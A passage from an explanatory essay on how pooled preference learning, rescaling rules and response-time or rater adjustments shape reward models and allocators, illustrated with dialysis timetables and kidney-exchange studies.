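| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who almost always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is. For large β, the pooled model's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum possible. Nash learning from human feedback achieves that minimum. It looks for a lottery over options that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise comparisons, rather than scoring each option.

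Pooled models can do much worse when the option that dominated the training data is unavailable. Suppose 97 patients value afternoon sessions at 1, evening at 0.2 and morning at 0, while three patients value morning at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly every comparison in the data involves afternoon. With β = 5, morning beats afternoon 3.6% of the time, mostly because of the three patients, and evening beats afternoon 3.2% of the time, so morning scores higher than evening. If the unit can't staff the afternoon, the model recommends morning sessions, worth 3 in total, instead of evening sessions, worth 19.4. Gölz and colleagues use a case of this form to study language models, which developers usually keep close to their original behaviour during training. Under that restriction, the pooled model's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it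 has no upper limit.

All these bounds depend on interpersonal comparisons. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. The assumption about range is weaker than the normalisations in earlier work on distortion, because a person need not use the whole range. But a utility of 0.1 still has to represent the same amount of welfare for each person, or the average has no meaning. In the example with 100 patients, suppose the 20 value evening sessions at only 0.1 and have a β of 50. They would make the same choices as before, but total welfare would be 2 with evening sessions and 8 with morning sessions, so evening would be a quarter as good as morning instead of 2.5 times as good.

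Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, still assume a common β but let the model respond differently to different groups of users. Their method achieves the best possible guarantee within several overlapping groups at once, and its distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Knowing something about users can therefore recover much of the lost welfare, if one step on the rating scale means the same gain for everyone.

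### Like asking an annotator at random

Wojtowicz and colleagues work out how pooling affects each annotator's welfare, which they measure by how well the model's decisions match that annotator's preferences. They assume that the score and each annotator's utility are both weighted sums of an option's features, that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it picks each option with the probability it predicts. Under these assumptions, pooled training has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as drawing an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice.

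With one question, drawing one of the six dialysis patients at random and following their choice leads to evening sessions 50.8% of the time, which is also the pooled model's prediction. With many questions and only a few weights, the model can't match the annotators on each question, but fitting makes the average of every feature the same in its choices as in theirs. For example, if the annotators' choices give kidneys to patients who would gain 12 years on average, so do the model's. Each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, so matching these averages gives each annotator the same expected welfare as following a randomly drawn annotator would.

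The result doesn't cover an allocator that always picks the option with the higher score. Such an allocator would open the dialysis unit in the evening every time, although a randomly drawn patient would choose evening only 50.8% of the time.

Annotators who choose inconsistently use only part of their influence, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the five patients started choosing evening every time, evening's share would rise from 50.8% to 84%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when choices are noisy, each annotator gains by answering as if their preferences were stronger. This incentive disappears if everybody always chooses the option they prefer, because each annotator already has full influence on every question.

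But equal votes can badly harm a small group with a great deal at stake. A randomly drawn annotator will usually side with the majority, even if the majority hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, and one of the remedies they propose is a minimum level of welfare for each person.

### Strong feelings or steady answers in the kidney data

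To see how large the loss might be in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate weights for each person in four datasets. One contains the kidney choices. Another comes from 412 Food Rescue, a food donation programme, where 19 people with different roles each made 45 choices between possible recipients. The other two contain trolley problems, in which people choose which of two groups to save, and choices between chatbot answers. For each dataset, they calculated how much welfare would be lost by following a randomly drawn annotator instead of maximising the sum of everyone's fitted utilities. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of annotators on the two sides of a question, so 0.66 means a split of 83 to 17.

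| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

In the kidney and food data, annotators mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against a recipient, but differed in how much weight they gave it. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed about the direction as well. This helps to explain why the loss is small for kidneys, but agreeing on direction isn't enough to keep the loss small, since it is larger for food than for chatbot answers.

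Annotators who agree that certain features should count in a patient's favour may still weight them differently, either in the trade-off between features or only in overall scale. The two annotators from the start of this section, with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and of 0.4 and 0.6, both favour Ann. A third, with weights of 0.3 for a year of life and 0.1 for a year of waiting, also counts both features in a patient's favour, but picks Ben 65% of the time. The third annotator makes a different trade-off, which choices can reveal. The first two differ only in overall scale, so their choices can't show whether one of them cares more.

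About 23% of the comparisons in the kidney data repeated a question the annotator had already seen, and annotators chose differently on 6.9% of these, which provides some evidence about noise in the data. Weighted sums correctly predicted 89.9% of the repeated choices. Adding squared terms, which let the value of an extra year rise or fall, increased this to 92.5%, close to the 93.1% that the annotators' consistency allows.

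When annotators are this consistent, pooling comes close to giving each of them an equal vote, but their fitted magnitudes can depend on a few answers. If an annotator picks the preferred patient on 99 of 100 questions instead of 93, those six answers increase the annotator's influence by 14% under pooling, but by 78% if the developer averages log-odds.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also limited the magnitudes by penalizing large weights. The magnitudes that remain may reflect how much annotators care, how consistently they choose, or how well a weighted sum describes the way they decide. How well a weighted sum fits clearly varies, since adding squared terms improved predictions for 56 of the 77 kidney annotators tested but not for the other 21.

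They also estimated how much each annotator's participation affects everyone else, by removing one person at a time and recalculating the others' welfare. To check these estimates, they split each annotator's answers into two random halves and repeated the calculation with each half. The two sets of results correlated at 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.46 for food donations, where each person had answered far fewer questions. The kidney data can therefore be used to identify the most influential annotators quite reliably, but not to tell whether their influence comes from strong feelings or steady answers.

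## Can rescaling each annotator's answers settle whose scale counts?

Since choices don't show whether an annotator cares a great deal or only answers consistently, a developer might decide that the overall size of an annotator's numbers shouldn't count. The developer can then normalise the numbers, which means rescaling everyone's by the same rule before adding them. For example, the annotator with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and the one with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would end up with identical scores. The developer no longer has to find out which of them cares more, but only by assuming that they care equally. There are also several ways to rescale, and they can lead to different decisions.

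### Two rules, two winners

The zero-one rule, which relative utilitarianism uses, rescales each person's numbers so that their worst option is at 0 and their best is at 1. Variance normalisation instead divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around that person's average. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference between each number and that average.

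Suppose the dialysis unit has four possible timetables, a, b, c and d. Ann's utilities for them are 10, 1, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 10, 10 and 0. Under the zero-one rule, a scores 1 + 0 = 1.0 and b scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so b wins. Ann's standard deviation is 4.21 and Ben's is 5. Under variance normalisation, a scores 10/4.21 = 2.38 and b scores 1/4.21 + 10/5 = 2.24, so a wins.

The results differ because Ann likes only one timetable while Ben likes two. Under the zero-one rule, Ben's numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5 and Ann's have one of 0.42, so his preferences affect the totals more on average. Variance normalisation removes this advantage by making the two standard deviations equal.

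Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, recount Sen's 1970 objection that treating everybody alike isn't enough to single out the zero-one rule as fair. A rule that sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes the numbers for all the options add up to 1 also treats everybody alike. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli similarly asked why we shouldn't equalise the gap between each person's best option and their average.

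| What the rule makes equal for Ann and Ben | Total for a | Total for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst (zero-one) | 1.00 | 1.10 | b |
| Gap between best and average | 1.38 | 2.14 | b |
| Sum of all options, with the worst at 0 | 0.91 | 0.59 | a |
| Average gap between any two options | 1.94 | 1.69 | a |
| Variance | 2.38 | 2.24 | a |

### Hausman's case for the zero-one rule

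Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that only the first row can be right if welfare is preference satisfaction. On that theory, a person's welfare depends only on how far the world matches their preferences, whatever they feel about it. A utility number then shows only an outcome's place in that person's ranking.

If the rankings are only ordinal, we can say that two people are both at the top or both at the bottom, but we can't compare their positions in between. Counting the alternatives above and below an outcome doesn't help, because the count depends on how finely we divide the alternatives. If we include lotteries, there are infinitely many alternatives both above and below the outcome.

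A cardinal scale with a top and a bottom shows what fraction of the way up an outcome lies, and Hausman thinks these fractions can be compared directly between people. Two people at the bottom of their rankings have none of their preferences satisfied, so neither can be lower than the other, and the same reasoning applies at the top. If we insist that Ben's worst outcome is worse than Ann's, we must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain. Hausman's argument for the rule therefore doesn't depend on the rule being fair. He thinks comparison remains impossible on a scale with no top or bottom.

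Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not only the options on offer. The unit's manager therefore can't change the result by adding a timetable that nobody would choose, as long as the patients had already thought of it. But this makes welfare depend on imagination. Suppose Ann and Ben have equally comfortable lives. Ann can't picture a life much better than hers, so she is at 0.9 on her scale, while Ben can picture far better lives and is at 0.5. A hospital that gave priority to the worse-off patient would choose Ben because he can imagine a better life than Ann can.

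Hausman accepts that such comparisons are ethically implausible. He concludes that if preference satisfaction can be compared only by a rule that gives unacceptable answers, welfare must be something else. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She adds that the requirement that a theory of welfare allow ethically acceptable comparisons can also be used against other plausible theories. For instance, someone who thinks welfare is pleasure also has to explain how to compare Ann's pleasure with Ben's.

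Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the other rules they describe show that Hausman is wrong. But Hausman can grant that other rules exist and still ask what they measure. If Ann and Ben had never conceived of anything but the four timetables, each would go from completely dissatisfied to completely satisfied by moving from their worst timetable to their best. Variance normalisation makes this move worth 2.38 for Ann and 2 for Ben, and it's hard to see what Ann would be getting more of. The rule is easier to defend as a way to share out influence than as a measure of how satisfied people are.

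### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are in fact concerned with influence. They focus on a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and can't compare the theories' units, but they expect their arguments to apply to people's utilities as well. They want each theory or person to have "equal say", which they define in two ways, and they ask which rules follow from reasonable axioms under each definition. The zero-one rule follows under one definition, but only variance normalisation follows under both, so they tentatively prefer it. Variance normalisation is also intuitive, because someone who is completely indifferent has a standard deviation of zero, so giving everyone the same standard deviation puts them all equally far from indifference.

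One difficulty is that the variance depends on how we count the options. Suppose the dialysis unit lists timetable a twice, with different colours of appointment card. Ann's standard deviation rises to 4.75 and Ben's falls to 4.90, so Ann's favourite, a, now loses to b by 2.11 to 2.25. Listing a twice would not affect the zero-one rule.

If the unit rescales separately for each decision, it runs into another problem. With only two options, every rule in the table gives each patient who has a preference the same gap between the two, so the result is a majority vote. When there are three or more options, majority votes between pairs can be circular. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend setting the scale once, using all the sets of options that might come up, weighted by likelihood. For an allocator, somebody would have to decide how likely each kind of patient is to appear, and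 that decision would affect how much each annotator counts.

Equal say also means that someone who is exactly indifferent has no influence, but would have as much as anyone else if they had the slightest preference.

Rescaling also changes how people can exploit a rule by exaggerating. If the unit added up the original numbers, b would win by 11 to 10, but Ann could make a the winner by doubling all of hers. Both normalisations cancel the effect of doubling, but they leave other ways to exaggerate. Under the zero-one rule, Ann can claim that b is as bad for her as c and d. That produces a three-way tie between a, b and c, and if the unit draws lots, her expected utility rises from 1 to 3.67. Under variance normalisation, a already wins, and the same claim would only lower its score to 2.31. Ben, however, can gain by pretending that he doesn't like c. His standard deviation falls to 4.33,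 so his preference for b counts for more, and b wins by 2.55 to 2.38.

An annotator could do much the same with kidney allocation. If everybody agrees that years of life should count, someone who also wants waiting time to count could answer as if only waiting time mattered, and rely on the others' answers to give weight to years of life.

### Is there a common unit?

A comparison of Ann's and Ben's utilities would be easier to defend if both could be measured against something outside them, as two people's heights can be measured with one ruler. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines people's utilities as comparable if there is some good, real or artificial, such that adding t units of it always raises everyone's utility by t. In the paper's simplest example, each person's utility is the amount they have of one commodity plus the value they personally place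 on another. If the first commodity is money, an extra pound adds 1 to anyone's utility.

The good can serve as a unit only if, for each person, more of it is better and adding the same amount to two outcomes never changes which one the person prefers. Money would fail the second condition if Ann preferred morning sessions only because she needed to work in the afternoon, and would switch to evenings if she were richer.

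Caradonna and Raines prove that when a common unit exists, a planner who uses only the comparisons that unit supports, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's axioms, must add people's utilities. Sen and his successors assumed that gains were comparable and worked out what followed. Caradonna and Raines give a condition under which a planner may treat gains as comparable, and it depends only on each person's own preferences.

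But there may be more than one common unit. Suppose Ann would give up £40 a month or 10 hours of free time to have evening sessions, and Ben would give up £100 or 5 hours to have morning sessions. If these rates of exchange never change, pounds and hours both pass the test. Morning sessions come out ahead by 100 to 40 when measured in pounds, but evening sessions come out ahead by 10 to 5 when measured in hours.

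The same thing happens with preferences between lotteries. Relative utilitarianism, adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and multiplying people's gains are all sums of comparable utilities, each in a different unit. If people's preferences are varied enough, every rule that qualifies is one of these three or a simple combination of them. This narrows the choice considerably, but Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among the remaining units requires further economic or normative considerations. They don't claim that their numbers reflect what anybody feels.

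### Following the majority

Developers of reward models also have to estimate the utilities before they can rescale them, because they usually see only choices. Several recent methods are meant to correct for differences between annotators at this stage. One of them, *The Sign Estimator*, is designed to recover the average of everyone's utilities from pooled choices, without data on who made them.

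Ordinary pooling gets this average wrong partly because it gives confident people less weight. The paper shows that, when the differences between options follow a bell curve, pooling produces a weighted average of people's preferences, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. A choice that goes one way with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for somebody who chooses an option 60% of the time and 0.05 for somebody who chooses it 95% of the time.

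The sign estimator replaces the usual logarithmic penalty with a count of right and wrong predictions, so the best scores are those that agree as often as possible with the majority on each pair. The majority's choice matches the average person's preference if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average. If the average person is indifferent between two options, then for everyone who leans towards one, somebody else leans equally far towards the other, and the choices split evenly. If the average person prefers one option, everybody's chance of choosing it is higher than in the indifferent case, so it gets a majority.

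The researchers tested this on 200 "digital twins", simulations of real people based on their answers to about 500 questions. A language model estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one chatbot answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted weights to each twin's probabilities and treated the average of these weights as the truth. With 200,000 simulated choices, the angle between the estimated weights and the true average fell from 63° with ordinary pooling to 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° would mean identical trade-offs. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than sorting users into two, three or five groups and fitting a model to each.

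But the sign estimator can't protect a minority with a lot at stake. For the previous section's six dialysis patients, it would pick evening sessions, which got 50.8% of the choices, even if all six patients' answers were equally noisy and mornings did more good. In the paper's own example, one option has a value of 1 for 70% of users and does great harm to the other 30%. The paper criticises ordinary pooling for choosing that option, but the sign estimator would choose it too, because about 51% of choices favour it.

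The test also assumes a comparison between twins. The researchers derived the "true" utilities from choice probabilities and assumed the same noise for every twin, so a twin that chose more decisively counted as caring more.

### Timing the answers

How long people take to choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence builds up randomly but drifts towards the preferred option at a speed v, which represents the difference in utility. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary b in either direction. A more cautious person has a higher boundary.

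If b is an annotator's caution and v is the strength of their preference, the chance of choosing the preferred option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), so we can estimate only their product from choices alone. The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. Because this time also depends on the ratio b/v, response times can help to separate caution from strength of preference.

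| Annotator | v | b | Chance of choosing Ann | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Strong preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Mild preference, more cautious | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

The second and third annotators make the same choices, but the third takes four times as long.

Echenique and colleagues want their method to work even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once, so they assume everybody has the same boundary. They estimate it mainly from the fastest answers, then use it to convert each choice and its response time into an estimate of v. They prove that the average of these estimates approaches the true average preference as the data grow. In theory, this removes the loss of welfare that Gölz and colleagues showed is unavoidable when using choices alone.

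Another test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of weights fitted separately to each person's choices. Ordinary pooling levelled off at a cosine similarity of about 0.994 with this target, and the new method reached 0.998, where 1 means exactly the same trade-offs. The gain was small because pooling was already close. The participants were choosing for themselves, and a fast answer about one's own money may not mean the same as a fast answer about who should get a kidney.

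The method's main weakness is that it assumes everyone has the same boundary. If caution varies, the method's estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the population, so slow answers from cautious people look like weak preferences. The researchers suggest estimating separate boundaries for identifiable groups. A developer with many answers from each annotator could estimate a boundary for each person. But comparing v between annotators would still assume that the same strength of preference makes everyone's evidence build up equally fast. Somebody who reads quickly or knows a lot about transplants might appear to care more than somebody who doesn't.

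### Adjusting people's ratings

Some datasets ask annotators for a score from 0 to 100, which seems to show strength of preference directly. But people use such scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, predicts each rater's scores from a shared reward model with the formula

score = slope × reward + offset.

Each rater has their own slope and offset. Estimates based on only a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each rater's estimates towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is how much raters really differ and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. If τ² and V are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average.

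Raj applied this to 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The typical error in predicting their scores was 25.5 points with one formula for everybody and 23.3 with this method, a reduction of 8.6%. In PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are, the reduction was 9.7%. Most of the gain in PRISM came from the offsets. Predictions improved for about 72% of raters but got worse for the other 28%.

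The adjustment almost never changes how the model ranks answers for a given rater, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number preserves the order. The model predicted the preferred answer in 68.3% of pairs both before and after. The adjustment can matter if a developer adds up scores from different raters. To put them on one scale, the developer would subtract each rater's offset and divide by their slope, which assumes that a point of the shared reward represents the same amount for everybody. But a rater with a steep slope may really see larger differences between answers. Raj reports that slopes in PRISM differ mostly because raters' values differ, not because their ratings are noisy, so dividing by the slope would remove some of the disagreement that the developer wanted to measure.

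### Trusting consistent annotators

A developer could also treat inconsistency as a sign of unreliability and give consistent annotators more influence. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. They multiply the gap between two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula by σ, which they call the annotator's "rationality", and let σ depend on characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Their algorithm alternates between improving its estimates of the shared rewards and those of σ.

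The model was fitted to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Annotators aged 55 to 64 had an estimated σ 0.28 higher than the baseline group, and for those somewhat familiar with language models it was 0.20 higher. Being fluent in English added only 0.009. For annotators who weren't sure whether they had used a language model directly, the estimated σ was 0.08 lower.

Under this model, an annotator with σ = 1 who picks Ann 73% of the time has the same preference as one with σ = 2 who picks her 88% of the time. When annotators disagree, those with a higher σ have more influence. Suppose one group has σ = 1 and picks Ann 73% of the time, and another group of the same size has σ = 2 and picks Ben 73% of the time. Ordinary pooling produces a tie, but this model ranks Ben first.

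The model assumes that everyone cares equally, but the same choices would fit a model in which older annotators have stronger preferences. The model also cannot represent legitimate disagreement, because an annotator whose choices consistently go against the shared reward gets a negative σ, which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that consistent annotators make different judgements from everyone else, not just less noisy ones, so giving them more influence may not be harmless. When they split the PluriHarms annotators at the median for consistency, the more consistent half rated requests as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed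 the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

Part of this link may be mechanical, since someone who calls nearly everything very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, developers who filter out inconsistent annotators, or give them less weight, would get a stricter allocator or chatbot even if they only meant to reduce noise. They couldn't easily correct for this using annotators' backgrounds. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, although Liu and colleagues found some differences between groups in PRISM.

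Nobody has shown that the stricter annotators are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Counting everyone equally also has a drawback, because some answers may not express a preference at all. One PRISM participant gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, an annotator scored a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Rescaling can change how much such answers count, but it can't create a preference the annotator didn't have.

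## What did the kidney exchange studies learn from choices between patients?

Rescaling annotators' numbers matters only if the allocator uses the size of those numbers. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) turned people's choices between patients into weights and tested them in a simulated kidney exchange. The order of the weights made a large difference to some patients, but the exact size of the weights made almost none.

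### Where the weights enter

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing living donor but can't use that donor's kidney. Suppose Ann and Ben have type B blood, and their donors have type A. A third patient, Cara, has type A blood and a type B donor. Cara can swap donors with Ann or with Ben, but her donor has only one kidney to give, so only one of them can get a transplant from the exchange.

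Exchanges also arrange longer rings, in which each donor gives to the next patient, but they usually limit a ring to two, three or four pairs. All the operations in a ring have to happen at once, so that no donor can back out after his own patient has received a kidney. A volunteer donor who has no patient can start a chain instead. Each possible transplant has a weight, and a computer program typically looks for the combination with the largest total weight. In the US exchange, a committee sets the weights using factors such as how hard the patient is to match and whether the patient has ever donated an organ.

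Freedman and colleagues took their weights from people's choices, but gave them a smaller role. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, counting each one equally. It then picks the combination of swaps with the largest total weight from those that reach this number. The weights can therefore determine the choice between Ann and Ben, because either swap treats two patients, but they can never reduce the number of transplants. The researchers set this limit because people in their survey chose only between individual patients and were never asked to choose between one patient and two.

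### Eight patients and 8,092 choices

The researchers asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to each name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as a feature to consider and 10 times as one to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 in favour and 9 against. Dependents came fourth, with 18 mentions in favour, and the researchers kept only the top three.

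The researchers gave each of three features two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight kinds of patient, and so 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people then chose who should get a single kidney in each pair, and the researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the choices.

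| Rank | Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 a month | No | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 a month | Yes | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 a day | No | 63.3% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 70 | 1 a month | No | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 a day | Yes | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
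| 6 | 70 | 1 a month | Yes | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 7 | 70 | 5 a day | No | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 70 | 5 a day | Yes | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

In this version of the model, the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. The top-ranked patient should therefore be chosen over the second in 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%, of choices. Taking the logarithms of these scores gives the kind used in the first section, where only differences matter.

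The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the fitted scores as weights and 20 times with equal weights. Half of the simulated matches fell through before surgery, because many do in real exchanges. The program matched about 62% of the pairs that joined under either set of weights. With equal weights, every kind of patient had roughly this chance, but with the fitted scores, the program matched top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as bottom-ranked ones. Almost all of the change affected pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are the hardest to match. The program matched other pairs, which have more options, at about the same rate either way.

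### Why the exact weights mattered so little

Freedman and colleagues doubted that the gaps between the scores meant much. The top score is more than four times the second, but they point out that this doesn't make saving a patient with the top score more than four times as important. When they replaced the scores with the evenly spaced weights in the last column, each kind of patient was about as likely as before to get a kidney. Other weights that kept the same order gave similar results.

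If Ann is the top-ranked kind of patient and Ben the second, she wins the tie whether her lead is 0.764 or 0.001. The size of the lead also makes no difference in bigger ties where one combination's patients rank at least as high in every place. But it can matter when the ranks are mixed. Suppose one combination treats patients ranked first and eighth, and another treats those ranked second and third. The first combination wins by 1.003 to 0.339 under the fitted scores, but loses by 1.993 to 1.997 under the evenly spaced weights. Ties like this must have been rare in the simulation, or their effects must have cancelled out.

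The size of the weights would matter much more if they could change the number of transplants. In another of the researchers' examples, a patient, Dan, can either swap donors with one other patient or join a ring with two others. Suppose the swap would be with Ann, ranked first, and the ring would include Ben, ranked second, and Cara, ranked third. Freedman and colleagues' program always picks the ring because the ring treats three people instead of two. A program that maximised the total of the fitted scores would pick the swap, because Ann's 1.000 exceeds Ben's and Cara's combined 0.339. With the evenly spaced weights, it would pick the ring.

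The survey can't determine which is right. If we take logarithms of all the fitted scores and shift them so that the lowest is zero, Ann has 5.89, Ben 4.45 and Cara 3.62. These numbers predict exactly the same choices between pairs of patients, but they make Ben and Cara together outweigh Ann, by 8.07 to 5.89.

One alternative is to ask people about such trade-offs directly. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that choices between patients confuse the means of an allocation system with its ends. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the yearly results of whole systems for allocating hearts. In one question, one system gives 0.7 more years of life per donated heart than the other and has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but performs 55 fewer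 transplants on patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants answered about 40 questions on average. Out of a total weight of 1, years of life gained received 0.37, survival on the waiting list received 0.28, and four other aims shared the rest.

The researchers trained an allocator to maximise the weighted total, so the size of the weights could affect every decision. In a simulation using US records from 2019, it scored 0.441, compared with 0.308 for the current US rules. Giving each heart to whoever would gain the most years scored 0.430, so most of the improvement didn't require the exact weights. Compared with that rule, the trained allocator gained 0.11 fewer years of life per heart but raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the weights, which depends on how they were normalised.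 Zilberstein and colleagues made each participant's weights add up to 1 before averaging them, which gives everyone the same total weight however strongly they feel.

### Drawing a new set of preferences for each kidney

Most participants in the kidney survey preferred the top-ranked patient to all the others, but some didn't, and a single set of scores never breaks a simple tie in favor of the patient they preferred. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same 8,092 choices to estimate how preferences vary. The model gives each person weights for youth, light drinking and the absence of cancer, and assumes that these weights follow a bell curve across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights from that distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's kidney. These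 sampled weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor.

Freedman judged each transplant by the recipient's place in the ordering drawn for that kidney, from 1 to 8. In 50 simulated runs, the average place was typically 4.06 with equal weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 3.24 with the drawn weights. All three programs matched about 62% of patients. The third program has a built-in advantage because it chooses transplants using the same orderings that the test uses to judge them. Freedman treats the average place as a proxy for individual welfare, but it measures how closely the allocation follows the annotators' values, not how well patients fare.

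For minority views, the effect is much like drawing an annotator at random, as in the section on pooling. If one ordering in ten puts a different patient first, that patient wins about one simple tie in ten instead of none. Less popular kinds of patient therefore got kidneys more often than under the single set of scores, though less often than under equal weights. The bell curve limits how well the method can represent a small group whose view is very different from everyone else's, because the fitted curve becomes wider but can't form a second peak where that group is.

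Drawing many sets of preferences also brings back the problem of whose scale to use. The program adds up scores from different draws, so they need a common scale, and Freedman rescales each set to lie between 0 and 1. As under the previous section's zero-one rule, someone who sees little difference between the eight patients can then have as much influence as someone who sees a huge difference.

### How often do people reverse their choices?

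Participants in the kidney exchange survey saw each pair only once, so if 81% of choices favour one patient, the survey can't show whether 81% of people would always make that choice or everyone would make it 81% of the time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* tested this in two studies by repeating six pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with about 60 pairs in each session. The analysis included only people who had completed at least half of the questions, 19 in one study and 52 in the other. For each repeated pair, it measured how often a person departed from their own most common choice, which can be at most half the time.

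On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time or less. On the three contested pairs in the larger study, they did so 12% to 14% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a repeated pair. People took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds for one pair compared with 9.1 for their usual answer, so carelessness is probably not the main reason for the changes. People changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

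Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions each. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Models of individual participants were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both.

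People in the more stable group increasingly relied on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they really thought. An allocator should presumably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone.

Giving the model a measure of stability doesn't help much either. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tried this with three kinds of model on two sets of kidney choices. Accuracy rose by up to 0.2 percentage points in four of the six tests and fell by 0.1 and 0.7 points in the other two.

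Reversals also change the fitted scale, because the Bradley–Terry model measures strength of preference by how consistently a person chooses. If a person picks the same patient 99% of the time, the fitted gap is 4.60, and at 86% it is 1.82. The smaller gap is appropriate if the person reverses because the patients seem almost equally deserving of the kidney. But suppose that tiredness flips 5% of all answers, including the easy ones. The patients stay in the same order, but large gaps shrink by a much greater percentage than small ones. A 99% choice rate falls to 94.1%, which reduces the gap by 40%, to 2.77, while a 60% rate falls to 59%, which reduces the gap by only 10%.

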